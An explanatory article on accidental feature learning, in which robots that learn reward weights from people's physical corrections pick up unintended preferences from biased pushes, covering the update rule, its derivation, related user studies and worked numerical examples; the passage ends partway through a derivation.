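# Accidental feature learning from biased human corrections in interactive reward learning

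## How a robot learns what a person wants from a push

Accidental feature learning is an error in which a robot that learns from a person's corrections infers a preference the person never had. It arises in interactive reward learning, a group of methods for teaching a robot its objective while it works. The person steps in when the robot does something they dislike, rather than writing the objective down, and the robot treats the intervention as evidence about what they want. But someone who pushes on a robot arm usually changes several things at once while meaning to change only one, so the robot can mistake the unintended changes for preferences.

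A robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee from a cabinet to a table, with a person sitting beside it. The arm holds the cup high. The person prefers it low, because a cup that slips from a height will break, so they push down on the arm.

### From disturbance to correction

Engineers long designed robot arms to survive a push and then carry on as before. An arm follows a planned path, and control engineers class whatever knocks it off that path as a disturbance. Some controllers resist the force. Others let the arm go slack while the person holds it, and pick up the old plan afterwards. The most common scheme, impedance control, which Neville Hogan put forward in 1985, makes the arm act as if a spring and a damper tied it to the planned path. In a simple version the motors supply a torque of

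K × (planned position − actual position) + B × (planned velocity − actual velocity)

where K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and B the strength of the damping. A person can press the cup down against this and will feel a soft resistance. When they let go, the cup rises again. As Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, point out, impedance control lets the person change where the arm is but never where it plans to go. Anyone who wants the cup low has to hold it low for the whole trip.

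*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) argues that a robot wastes information if it doesn't learn from a person's push. The arm follows the path that is best under its current objective, so if a person takes the trouble to intervene, that objective is probably wrong. The robot can treat the push as a correction, use it to infer a better objective, and finish the current task under that objective.

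### The objective as a weighted sum

To learn an objective from a push, the robot needs a form for the objective to take. Bajcsy and colleagues use a standard one. A feature is a measurable aspect of the task, such as the cup's closeness to the table, and it has a value between 0 and 1 at every moment. Adding up a feature's values along a path gives its feature count, Phi. Each feature also has a weight, theta, for how much it matters. The reward of a path is

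R = theta · Phi

which means: multiply each feature count by its weight and add the results. A positive weight on closeness to the table makes low paths score well. A weight of zero means the feature does not matter either way.

The coffee example has three features: the cup's closeness to the table, its closeness to the person's body, and the length of the path, which keeps the arm from wandering. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the longer account of the same method, holds the weight on path length fixed in its simulations, so only two weights are left to learn, written (table, person). The fixed weight also sets the scale for the other two, because doubling all three would not change the best path.

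The robot does not know the person's true weights, theta*, so it works with an estimate. Bajcsy and colleagues also subtract a penalty for the force the person has to apply, since someone who wants the cup low would presumably prefer not to have to push it there.

Losey and colleagues have the robot learn weights rather than just remember the corrected path because weights carry over. If the person has pushed the cup closer to one table, a robot that has raised its table weight will also go lower over a second table further on.

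### From the push to a new path

The robot first uses a trajectory optimiser to search for the path with the highest reward under its current weights. This program adjusts a path bit by bit until no small change improves it. If both unknown weights are zero, only length affects the reward, and the best path is a straight line. The arm follows the line under impedance control, so it gives way safely when someone touches it.

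Then the person pushes. A push is a force at one moment, and the robot has to get from it to a whole path that the person might have had in mind. It does this by trajectory deformation, which Losey and O'Malley developed:

intended path = own path + mu × A⁻¹ × U

Here U is a list with one entry for each moment of the path. Every entry is zero except the current one, which holds the push. The matrix A ties each point to its neighbours, so the path bends smoothly, like a strip of spring steel clamped at both ends. Without A, adding U to the path would move only one point. The number mu sets how far a push of a given strength bends the path. Losey and O'Malley derived their version of the curve by balancing the person's force against jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because people's own reaching movements keep jerk low. Bajcsy and colleagues used a matrix based on acceleration,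 and Losey and colleagues later used one based on velocity. The choice matters somewhat because the "intended trajectory" is a guess whose shape the designer picked.

With two paths in hand, the robot counts features along both and moves its weights toward whatever the bend increased:

new theta = old theta + alpha × (Phi of the intended path − Phi of its own path)

The learning rate, alpha, sets the step size. Losey and colleagues call this rule all-at-once learning because it changes every weight whose feature count differs between the two paths. They also propose an alternative that changes one weight per push. After the update, the robot plans the best path under the new weights, and the loop starts again.

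The robot replans from the original start to the goal, even though it is already partway there. Planning from the arm's current position would save computing time, but the plan would then always run through wherever the person had just dragged the arm, and the spring would never pull. People use that pull to feel where the robot plans to go and whether it needs another correction.

The arm could just follow the bent path without learning anything from the push, as in Losey and O'Malley's method. Losey and colleagues compared this with learning from the push in a simulation where a person wants the cup kept away from a laptop. With bending alone, each correction changed only part of the path, and the changes added up slowly. The learning robot started avoiding the laptop on its own after four corrections, and the simulated person needed less effort to correct it.

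### One clean push

Now some numbers. Let the person's true weights be (0.5, 0): they want the cup near the table and are indifferent to how near it comes to their body. The robot starts at (0, 0), and the learning rate is 1. Suppose the person presses straight down, and the bent path has a table count 0.3 higher than the robot's own, with the person count unchanged. Then

new theta = (0, 0) + 1 × (0.3, 0) = (0.3, 0)

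The robot replans and carries the cup lower for the rest of the trip, though probably not quite low enough, because its estimated weight for the table is 0.3 and the true weight is 0.5. A second clean push that raised the table count by 0.2 would close the gap. Losey and colleagues simulated a person with these same true weights who guided the arm exactly as the weights required, and the robot's estimates settled at 0.5 for the table and 0 for the person.

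The 0.3 depends on how hard the person pushed and on mu and alpha, which the designer chose, so it doesn't measure how much the person cares. From a single push, the robot mostly learns which direction to change the weight. It learns how large the weight should be over several rounds, as the person keeps pushing until the behaviour suits them.

The zero in (0.3, 0) is suspect because one push can change several features at once. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives the example of someone dragging a robot arm away from a laptop, which also moves the arm relative to the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. If the person in the coffee example also pulls the cup a little toward their body each time, the second number will not stay at zero.

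### Where the update comes from

The rule looks like something an engineer might have guessed, but Bajcsy and colleagues derive it from a statistical model of the person.

They begin with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is a decision problem where part of the state of the world is hidden. The hidden part here is theta*, and each push is an observation of it. Interpreting the observation takes a human model, an assumption about how a person with given preferences would act. Theirs is common both in cognitive science and in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers objectives from behaviour. People usually choose good actions, and better ones are exponentially more likely. For paths, this becomes

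P(intended path, given own path and theta) ∝ exp(theta · Phi(intended) − lambda × ‖intended − own‖²)

The first term favours paths the person values. The second makes big bends unlikely because they take effort, and lambda sets how much that effort counts. If two bends take the same effort but one is worth one unit of reward more to the person, the model makes that one e (about 2.7) times as likely. So the model allows for clumsy pushes, provided that mistakes are rarer when they lose more reward.

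The symbol ∝ hides a difficulty. To get an actual probability, one has to divide by the same expression summed over every path the person could have intended, and that is hopeless while the arm is moving. Bajcsy and colleagues use Laplace's method, which replaces the awkward sum with a bell-shaped approximation centred on the robot's own path. What remains is

P ≈ exp(theta · (Phi(intended) − Phi(own)) − lambda × ‖intended − own‖²)

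The approximation should work best when the robot's path is already nearly right, which is a slight drawback because the method is meant for robots that need correcting.

Next comes a prior, a statement of which weights are plausible before anyone has pushed. They choose a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the starting weights theta0 with variance alpha. The most probable weights after several pushes are the ones that maximise the log of the prior times the probabilities of the pushes. Dropping everything that does not contain theta leaves

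sum over pushes of theta · (Phi(intended) − Phi(own)) − ‖theta − theta0‖² / (2 × alpha)

The sum draws theta toward whatever the pushes increased, and the last term holds it near its starting point. The effort penalty has vanished, since it never involved theta. Setting the derivative to zero gives

theta = theta0 + alpha × sum over pushes of (Phi(intended) − Phi(own))

and taking the pushes one at a time gives the update rule above.

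The learning rate is the variance of the prior, so the less sure the designer is of the starting weights, the further each push moves them. The formula also doesn't account for whether a weight is already correct. A push that raises the table count by 0.3 adds 0.3 to the table weight, whether that weight was 0 or 5. Learning therefore stops at the right answer only if the person stops pushing.

### What the shortcuts cost

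Solving the POMDP fully would require the robot to track every possible set of weights and plan for everything the person might do later. Losey and colleagues note that solvers of the time could not find exact answers within a second even for a toy problem with four state variables, and a seven-jointed arm has many more. Several approximations let the method run in real time. The robot plans as though it will know the true weights from the next moment on (the QMDP approximation), so it never acts just to find out what the person wants. It keeps one best estimate of the weights instead of a full probability distribution, and it reasons about whole paths instead of finding the best action in every possible state. In addition to the Laplace step, it treats the pushes as independent of one another given theta.

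Losey and colleagues measured part of the performance lost through approximation in a simulation small enough to run the QMDP solution in full, with a single weight that could only be 0 or 1. They scored each method by regret, which is how much worse the robot's behaviour is than the best behaviour, judged by the person's true weights. When the simulated person followed the human model, normalised regret was 0.55 for the QMDP solution and 0.62 for the fast method. They call that difference negligible next to the gap between either method and plain impedance control. The comparison reveals little about the effect of the QMDP shortcut, since both methods use it.

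### The same rule in web search

The update used in 2017 had already appeared in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012), which used search engines as a leading example. Suppose an engine shows a ranking of pages, and the user clicks on the second and fourth results. The clicks imply that the user would have preferred a ranking with those two on top, which is probably not the best possible ranking but is better than the one shown. The paper's algorithm, the preference perceptron, subtracts the features of the displayed ranking from those of the improved one and adds the difference to the weights, which is the same as the robot's update with alpha set to 1.

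If each piece of feedback achieves at least a fixed fraction of the possible improvement, average regret after T rounds provably shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and no algorithm can beat that rate in general. When feedback falls short of that fraction, the bound gains a second term proportional to the average shortfall. More rounds shrink that term only if the feedback improves.

Shivaswamy and Joachims used recorded Google searches by 16 students to test whether real feedback improves rankings. The ranking implied by the clicks was better than the displayed one for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. For most of the rest, the clicks implied no change.

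Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, applied the preference perceptron to robot arms. In one version of their system, the user takes hold of the arm and moves one point of the proposed path to a better place, and the robot improves on its next attempt. Bajcsy and colleagues derive the same update rule from their model of the person, but their method bends the whole path around the push and changes what the robot does during the current task.

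The approach is still widely used. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that most earlier work on learning from corrections treats them as evidence about the parameters of a reward function. According to *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026), the usual assumption is that the person prefers the corrected behaviour to the behaviour it replaces, but that the correction need not be optimal.

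### Learning against springing back

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds, using a seven-jointed JACO2 arm. Each person worked with one version of the robot that learned from pushes and another that ran the same software with the weight update switched off, which made it an ordinary impedance controller. The arm carried a cup in three tasks and began each with a wrong objective, which made it tilt the cup in one task, carry it too high above the table in another, and pass it over a laptop in the third. Participants tried every task twice with each version. The researchers chose the true objective themselves and showed participants the desired path beforehand, because they had no way of knowing what each person wanted.

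The learning robot did better than the impedance robot on all three main measures. Participants applied less total force (F(1,116) = 86.29, where F compares the difference between conditions with the leftover variation) and spent less time in contact with the arm (F = 75.52). The cup's path also came closer to the desired one (F = 21.85). Each difference had a p-value below 0.0001. On seven-point survey scales, participants gave the learning robot an average of 5.1 for understanding what they wanted, against 1.7 for the impedance robot, and 4.8 against 1.8 for being a good collaborator.

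Participants did not find the robot any more predictable. One said that after a hard enough push it would sometimes "fall into another mode" and then do the job properly, which fits a robot replanning its whole path after one update.

Ten technically trained people is a small and unusual sample, but effects this large are hard to attribute to chance, and the participants' subjective ratings agree with the force measurements. The tasks are a more serious limitation. Each used only two features, path length and the feature that needed correcting, so the robot had only one weight to learn. A sloppy push could make that weight too large or too small, but it could not make the robot learn an unintended feature, because there were no other weights to change.

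## What accidental feature learning is and why people's corrections are biased

Suppose the person in the coffee example presses the cup down and drags it slightly toward themselves. As before, the table count of the bent path is 0.3 higher than that of the robot's own path, but now the person count is also 0.1 higher. With a learning rate of 1, the robot's weights go from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.1). The robot will carry the cup lower, as the person wanted, but it will also carry it closer to their body, which they didn't ask for.

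Losey and colleagues distinguish unintended corrections from unintended learning. An unintended correction is a change the push makes to a feature the person meant to leave alone, here the extra 0.1 in the person count. Unintended learning, or accidental learning, is the resulting change in the robot's weight for that feature, here the 0.1 added to the person weight. The two values are equal only because the learning rate is 1. A robot with a plain impedance controller also receives unintended corrections all the time, but it doesn't learn from them.

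A robot has learned a feature accidentally when four things are true:

1. The robot already represents the feature and can change its weight.
2. The person does not want that weight changed.
3. The person's correction changes the feature anyway.
4. The robot changes the weight as if the person had wanted this.

Losey and colleagues used a similar definition in a questionnaire for people who had corrected their robot. In separate items, the researchers asked whether the robot had wrongly updated its understanding of things the person did not want to change, and whether the person had to re-teach something the robot knew well at the start.

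### Noise and bias

Nobody pushes exactly the same way twice. Suppose four downward pushes change the person count by +0.1, −0.1, +0.05 and −0.05. Each one moves the person weight, but the total is zero. This is noise. Now suppose the changes are +0.15, −0.05, +0.1 and 0. They vary just as much, but they add up to 0.2, because on average each push drags the cup 0.05 closer to the person. That average is the bias. In general

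change in person count on one push = b + e

where b is the person's consistent lean and e is a random error that averages to zero. The update rule adds up both parts without distinguishing them.

A bias can also affect the feature the person means to change. According to *Involuntary Stabilization in Discrete-Event Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), people who try to reproduce a force tend to press too hard when the force is small and too lightly when it is large, and the crossover point varies widely from person to person. In the coffee example, this would make the table weight grow too fast or too slowly. This isn't accidental feature learning, because the robot wouldn't learn anything about the person's body.

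### Hard cases

Suppose a person's hand trembles during one push and moves the cup toward them. This meets all four conditions for accidental learning, although the next tremor is as likely to move the weight back. Accidental learning can therefore happen without bias, but it accumulates when the corrections are biased.

Some features have to change together. A cup that dips toward the table travels further than one that moves in a straight line, so any successful push for a lower cup also lengthens the path. The person accepts the longer path but doesn't want the robot to give length less weight in general. If the robot could also learn the length weight, even a perfect push would reduce it. This is also accidental learning, because the second condition concerns the weight, not the path. Losey and colleagues' mathematics allows for features that change together. The ideal correction for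 one weight changes the feature counts just as the robot's best path would if that weight changed, and this can change several counts at once. The harm should be temporary if the person keeps guiding the arm accurately, because the updates stop only when the robot's path has the same feature counts as the path the person wants.

If the person wants the cup both low and within reach, the robot is right to raise both weights, and it has learned nothing by accident. But someone who only wants the cup low can give an identical push. The push alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether the robot has learned something by accident; one also has to know what the person wanted.

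People also change their minds. Losey and colleagues acknowledge that someone's objective can differ from day to day, though their model holds it constant during a task. Someone might deliberately pull the cup closer on Monday, then push it away on Tuesday because they now want it further away. That push would look much like one made to undo accidental learning, so counting reversals would overstate how often accidental learning happens.

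The last case is a push about something for which the robot has no feature. Suppose the person steers the cup around a vase that the robot doesn't represent, and the detour brings the cup closer to their body. The robot can't learn about the vase, but it will raise the person weight. All four conditions hold for that weight, so this counts as accidental feature learning even if the person steered perfectly. The error comes from the robot's missing feature, so steadier pushing wouldn't help. The robot would have to detect that its features explain the push poorly.

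### Why the arm does not go where the person pushes it

A cup's position and orientation take six numbers to describe, three for each. An arm with seven joints has one more than it needs to set these, so its elbow can swing while the cup stays still. Someone guiding the arm by hand therefore has to manage more than the cup's height. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ways of showing tasks to an arm and noted that guiding it by hand requires attention to its whole configuration, not just its gripper. Eight people took part, five of whom had never guided a robot by hand. When the robot replayed the hand-guided movements, it succeeded 88% of the time at picking up a peg, 83% at touching a probe to a target, which needs careful alignment, and 58% at wrapping a cable. Cable wrapping is also hard for other reasons, so these figures give only a rough idea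 of how much orientation matters.

The arm's inertia adds to the difficulty. Tuma, Monetti and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support*, had 16 people guide a seven-jointed arm around a rectangle with a marker. They chose the task because straight lines and sharp corners are hard to follow accurately with such an arm. In the standard mode, the motors only cancel gravity, so the person has to overcome the arm's inertia alone. Tuma and colleagues found that this made the direction of movement hard to control and led to more frequent and more forceful adjustments. Their controller, which helps move the arm in the direction of the push, reduced the effort people needed, but the study was too small to confirm that it made them more accurate.

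All this could just be noise, but an arm can also turn a perfectly aimed push into a lean. A simplified arm with two joints and two metre-long links shows how. One link stands straight up from the base, and the other points horizontally from its top toward a person sitting opposite, with the cup at the end. The person presses straight down on the cup. Both joints are a metre from the cup horizontally, so the push exerts the same torque on each.

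In Losey and colleagues' method, the robot registers a push as torques at its joints and bends the planned path of each joint in proportion. Here, then, both joints turn by the same small angle, say 0.01 radians:

- The upper joint lowers the cup by 1 cm.
- The base joint lowers it by another 1 cm, but also tips the upright link forward, which carries the cup 1 cm toward the person.

The intended path therefore passes 2 cm lower and 1 cm closer to the person, with the cup tilted by about one degree, even though the person pushed straight down. The same push from that position would give the same result every time. The numbers would be different for a real seven-jointed arm and would change with the arm's posture. The effect can't arise in Losey and colleagues' simulations because the robot there is a single point moving in a plane.

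Some robots yield more easily in certain directions than in others. In *Leveraging Passive Compliance of Soft Robotics for Physical Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), people carried loads with a soft robot whose arm had this unevenness, which the researchers could reduce but not remove.

### How a person's body could add a lean

People might pull a cup toward themselves for several reasons. Someone who reaches for it with a straight arm will move their hand in an arc around the shoulder. If the arm is 60 cm long and starts horizontal, lowering the hand by 30 cm brings it about 8 cm closer to the body, unless the person leans forward. Pulling may also take less effort than pushing away. In Losey and colleagues' human model, equal bends toward and away from the person have the same effort penalty, so the model can't represent someone who finds one easier.

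There is decent evidence that people favour some directions of arm movement over others. In *Load emphasizes muscle effort minimization during selection of arm movement direction*, Wang and Dounskaia (2012) seated 13 people at a table and had them repeatedly slide a fingertip from the centre of a circle to its edge, in as many directions as possible. The movements still clustered along the diagonals, which Wang and Dounskaia attribute mostly to people driving one joint and letting the other swing along. With a weight of about 450 grams strapped to the wrist, people made more movements at right angles to the forearm, where the arm's inertia resists least. So effort mattered little for a free arm and more for a loaded one, and someone pushing against a robot's virtual spring is working against a load. *Direction-dependent differences in the quality and quantity of horizontal reaching* also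 notes that people reach more slowly along the line of the forearm than across it, whether or not they have had a stroke.

But these people could move in any direction they liked, and someone with a definite target might compensate for their arm's bias toward certain directions. *Motor biases reflect a misalignment between visual and proprioceptive reference frames* draws on reaching experiments from the past 30 years and finds that people do miss targets in systematic ways. A mismatch between where things are relative to the eyes and where they are relative to the body explained these errors best, and mechanical limits of the arm did not account for them. This counts against the simple explanation based on arcs and effort, at least for unloaded reaching. The errors also varied with the target's location, so a person who errs in one direction at the start of the cup's trip may err in another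 at the end.

### When people step in

People's choice of when to correct a robot can also skew their corrections. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested three assumptions common in methods for learning from corrections: that people intervene only when the robot is about to make a mistake, that they can tell when that is, and that they trade off precision against physical effort.

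Sixty people each supervised a seven-jointed robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the matching hole. They could grab the arm and redirect it at any time. Half of them supervised a competent robot, which would have succeeded in 75% of trials if left alone. The other half supervised one that would have succeeded in only 25%. When the robot was going to fail, it headed for a hole of the wrong colour half the time and missed the holes altogether the other half.

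The researchers also varied the robot's movement style. Predictable motion took a short, efficient path. Legible motion exaggerated the path so that an observer could guess the destination early, and illegible motion first headed toward places other than the destination. The two levels of competence and three styles made six groups of ten people. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it did well. In fact, the robot followed a script, and everyone received the full bonus.

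Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the competent robot and give it more leeway. The opposite happened.

| | Mostly failing robot | Mostly succeeding robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures that people let happen | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Path remaining at first correction, predictable motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| Path remaining at first correction, legible motion | 4.4% | 16.1% |

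When the robot's motion was predictable or legible, people stepped in about a second earlier with the competent robot than with the poor one. Legibility made no significant difference to how well they judged whether a correction was needed. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. People missed fewer corrections in the second half of the session, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that they gave up on a robot that never improved. The timings are less secure than the error rates in the table because the timing analysis treated all corrections as independent, although many came from the same person. This makes the timing results look more certain than they are.

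Needless corrections matter most for accidental learning. If a robot's weights are already right, any change from a needless push makes them worse. These results suggest that a robot that works well will receive more such pushes. Missed corrections do a different kind of harm, since a robot that takes silence as approval will learn that its failures were fine.

The evidence linking effort to precision is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Wang and colleagues measured effort by the torque a person applied over the whole correction, and precision by how close the gripper was to the correct position and angle when they let go. They report that the two go together and take this as support for the assumed trade-off. But effort barely predicted precision. The rank correlations in the six groups ranged from 0.01 to 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match. Only two, 0.17 and 0.18, were clearly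 above zero, both for the mostly failing robot.

This measure of precision also can't show whether people tend to miss in one direction, because it records only how far the gripper was from the goal. Someone who always stopped 2 cm short on the side nearest their body would get the same score as someone who missed by 2 cm in a different direction each time.

### The larger dataset

Wang and colleagues describe a larger dataset from the same experiment in their 2026 paper on correction timing. The dataset has 120 participants, 7,435 episodes and 3,585 correction trajectories. The 2025 paper reports half as many participants and about 1,950 corrections. Both papers analyse only the first correction in each trial.

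Many people waited until the robot had nearly finished before correcting it. Corrections in the early part of the movement made up just 6.5% of the data, too few for Wang and colleagues to analyse separately. People then usually let go very close to the correct hole, which helps a robot that needs to know which hole to use. But the data are less useful for studying preferences about a whole path, like wanting a cup low all the way across a table, because a correction that begins near the end leaves little of the path to correct.

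Wang and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether and when someone would intervene. One version used only the efficiency of the robot's path, in line with the human model behind the update rule. Another added six other properties of the motion, such as whether the arm was heading straight for the goal and how steadily it kept its direction. This second version predicted interventions better, especially when the data included late corrections. Removing the distance to the goal improved its predictions in most comparisons. People seem to react to how the robot has been moving, not just to how much reward it could lose, so the usual human model leaves out part of why people correct the robot.

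### Has anyone measured the lean?

No published study seems to have measured a consistent bias toward one feature in people's real corrections of a robot. Losey and colleagues simulated a person who tends to pull the cup toward their body, but they programmed that tendency into the simulation. Their second user study counted how often real pushes moved a feature weight the wrong way. That count can show that accidental learning happens, but not that people's pushes lean in a consistent direction. The 2026 dataset could be more informative because Wang and colleagues modelled where people let go relative to the goal, but they do not report whether those positions were off to one side on average.

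The closest measurement comes from a stroke study, *Separating the control of moving and holding in human post-stroke arm paresis*. Participants were told to relax while holding the handle of a robot, which moved their hand to between 15 and 25 positions and kept it at each for five seconds. Arms weakened by a stroke pushed on the handle involuntarily, and pushed harder when the hand was far from the body. The same people's other arms pushed little or not at all. So some people who might well use an assistive robot do exert a steady, unintended force. The result is mildly reassuring for everyone else, although a relaxed arm may behave quite differently from one trying to move a cup.

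An experiment to settle this wouldn't be hard to design. In *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) did something similar with people who steer by sipping and puffing on a straw. They repeatedly displayed a command, such as a soft puff, asked the person to produce it, and recorded what the device measured. This gave them a profile for each of ten people of how the measured actions differed from the intended ones. With a robot arm, researchers could ask people to change only the cup's height and record how every other feature changed, including the direction of each change. Repeating the task from the opposite side of the table would help separate the possible causes. If the cup's unintended sideways movement reversed direction when the person switched sides, the cause would probably be the person's body, whereas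 if the direction stayed the same, it would probably be the arm.

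## How a biased correction becomes a wrong preference

Nobody has shown that real people's pushes on a robot arm are biased in one direction. If they are, the update rule determines how that bias changes the learned preference, and we can work out the change with simple arithmetic.

In the coffee example, the true weights are (0.5, 0), and the robot's estimate starts at (0, 0) with a learning rate of 1. This time the lean is stronger, and the person's first push raises the table count by 0.3 and the person count by 0.2.

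### One push around the loop

The person presses the cup down and accidentally pulls it toward themselves. The arm measures a single force, and the measurement doesn't show that the downward part was deliberate and the sideways part was a slip.

The robot then bends its planned path using a linear formula, so both parts of the force spread along the path in the same way. A tug that lasts a fraction of a second becomes a smooth detour toward the person, starting well before the point of contact and ending well after it.

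The feature counts of the two paths differ by (0.3, 0.2), so the weights become (0.3, 0.2). The replanned path is lower but also closer to the person. It still isn't low enough, so the person pushes again with the same bias.

The robot learns the wrong preference even though every step works as designed. The error starts in the human model, which makes a push more likely the higher its feature changes score under the human's weights. A person weight of 0.2 makes this push about 4% more likely than a person weight of zero does (the ratio is e to the power 0.2 × 0.2). The prior is centred on zero and favours zero by only about 2%, so the wrong weight of 0.2 is about 2% more probable overall. The robot adopts it because it keeps only the most probable set of weights and discards the narrow margin.

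### An error that does not fade

Because each update starts from the result of the last one, the robot's weights always equal their starting values plus alpha times the sum of the feature differences from all the pushes so far. Early and recent pushes count equally in this sum. Suppose the person's first push changes the feature counts by (0.3, 0.1) and two clean pushes of (0.1, 0) follow. The weights end at (0.5, 0.1). The table weight is now right, but the person weight is as wrong as it was after the first push, because the clean pushes did not change it. In this form of the update rule, the prior only sets the step size, so it does not pull the weight back toward its starting value.

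Only a push that lowers the person count by 0.1 can undo the extra 0.1, and the lean works against that push. Someone with a lean of 0.05 who tries to remove 0.1 removes only 0.05 and has to try again. If they also lift the cup a little as they push it away, the table weight drops below 0.5, and they have to press down once more, which may add another lean.

### Parts of the task nobody touched

A push bends the robot's path around one moment. Losey and colleagues have the robot learn weights from pushes because weights apply everywhere, so what the robot learns at one table carries over to the next.

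An accidental weight affects the rest of the path in the same way. If the person leans while pushing the cup down near the cabinet, the robot will also carry it closer to them over the table. The effect may even be larger there, because the path's two ends are fixed and it has more room to shift in the middle of the trip than near the cabinet. The person may not connect the cup's drift over the table with a hand movement they made several seconds earlier.

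Sometimes a wrong preference doesn't show in the scene where the robot learned it. Ngui and colleagues placed a cup beside a laptop and moved a virtual arm away from both, to teach it to avoid only the laptop. All four models they trained on these movements learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had stood, rather than the laptop itself. A robot with that preference behaves well until someone moves the laptop. These models learn what the feature is, rather than how much a known feature matters, but the correction is ambiguous in the same way.

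### Noise and bias over many pushes

Suppose the person keeps pushing for a lower cup and never reacts to its drifting closer. Each push changes the person count by b + e, where b is the lean and e is a random error with standard deviation s. After n pushes, the person weight is

alpha × (n × b + the sum of the n random errors)

The random errors average to zero over many repetitions of the task. Within a single task, they rarely cancel completely. Their sum wanders, and its typical distance from zero is s × √n. The update rule adds up its evidence rather than averaging it, so even pure noise makes the weight less reliable as the pushes go on. Bias just grows faster. With a mild lean of 0.05, random errors of 0.1 and a learning rate of 1, the person weight goes wrong by these amounts:

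| Number of pushes | Typical error from noise | Error from bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

The errors from noise and bias are equal after (s/b)² pushes, which is four here. A trip with a cup of coffee might involve only a handful of corrections, so noise could cause as much error on a single trip as a mild bias does. The difference is clearer across many trips or many people with the same bias. Noise makes some robots stay too close to the person's body and others too far from it, while bias shifts them all in the same direction.

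Lowering the learning rate reduces the noise in the person weight but not the bias. If the designer halves the learning rate, the person needs about twice as many pushes to teach the same table weight. The noise then falls by about 30%, because each error counts half as much and twice as many errors cancel more fully. The bias does not change, because there are twice as many pushes and each adds half as much.

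One version of Shivaswamy and Joachims's guarantee for the preference perceptron similarly allows for noise. Individual corrections may make things worse, but the bound on expected regret still holds if the feedback is good enough on average. The guarantee does not make the same allowance for bias that worsens the average correction.

### A person who pushes back

Someone who sees a cup of hot coffee drifting toward them will probably do something about it. A simple model shows what happens then. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Let every push contain the lean b plus a deliberate part that works against the accidental weight, in proportion k to its remaining error. The true person weight is zero, so

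new person weight = old person weight + alpha × (b − k × old person weight)

With b = 0.2, k = 0.6 and a learning rate of 1, the person weight goes 0.2, 0.28, 0.312, 0.325, and approaches b/k, or about 0.33, instead of returning to zero. At that value, the lean and the deliberate part of each push cancel. The person tries to move the cup away by 0.2, but the lean draws it back by 0.2. The person count doesn't change, so the robot's person weight stays at b/k however many times the person tries.

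The learning rate does not appear in b/k, but it does affect how much the person weight fluctuates. If each push also has a random error of 0.1, the weight ends up fluctuating around 0.33, by about 0.11 at a learning rate of 1 and by about 0.03 at a learning rate of 0.1. A designer who lowers the learning rate could therefore get a steadier weight that still centers on the wrong value.

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, prove a general result of this kind for stochastic gradient descent, which improves an estimate by taking steps along a measured slope. With a constant step size, and under a condition that rules out slopes that are too flat, their error bound levels off at a value with two parts, one from noise and one from bias. Smaller steps shrink the noise part but leave the bias part unchanged.

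They also show that some biases do no lasting harm. If the bias is always smaller than the true slope, it vanishes as the estimate approaches the right answer, so the method still gets there, only more slowly. For the coffee cup, it therefore matters whether the lean shrinks as the pushes get smaller. The value b/k applies if people drag the cup toward themselves by the same amount on every push, however gently they press. But if a person's arm moves 1 cm sideways for every 2 cm it moves down, the lean shrinks along with the pushes.

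Suppose the person pushes against both errors with k = 0.6, and each push raises the person count by half as much as the table count. The pushes for height get smaller as the table weight approaches 0.5, and the person weight falls from 0.15 to 0.12, 0.07 and 0.04, and continues toward zero. The person weight falls this way only if the person notices the drift and resists it. If they care only about height, the table weight settles at 0.5 and the person weight at 0.25.

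A biased estimate can also drift without limit. Ajalloeian and Stich construct a case where this happens because the slope that should restore the estimate never has a strength above 1, while a constant bias of 2 acts against it. Similarly, if a person leans by 0.2 but never nudges the cup back by more than 0.1, their robot's person weight would rise by 0.1 on every push for as long as they kept pushing.

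How well this fits real people depends mostly on k, and a steady, proportional response is probably too simple. Wang and colleagues describe people as intervening when an error crosses their threshold of tolerance, drawing on earlier work that divides a robot's actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Someone with a threshold ignores a small drift and stops pushing once the cup is low enough, and the person weight then stays at its current value. In the sequence that tends to 0.33, the weight might stop at 0.2 after one push or at 0.28 after two. A tolerant person can therefore end up with a smaller wrong weight than a persistent one, because every further push includes the lean.

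### When a push does more harm than good

Although biased, the first push of (0.3, 0.2) taught the robot something true about the table as well as something false about the person. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) derive a test in *StROL* for whether a push does more good than harm. They use Lyapunov analysis, a method from control theory that relies on a steadily falling quantity to show that a system will settle. Here the quantity is the squared distance between the robot's weights and the true ones.

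Let e be the remaining error, theta* minus theta, and let g be the direction of the update, which for the all-at-once update is the feature difference. After the push, the remaining error is e − alpha × g. Its squared length is

|e − alpha × g|² = |e|² − 2 × alpha × (e · g) + alpha² × |g|²

This is less than |e|², meaning that the push has helped, exactly when

alpha × |g|² < 2 × (e · g)

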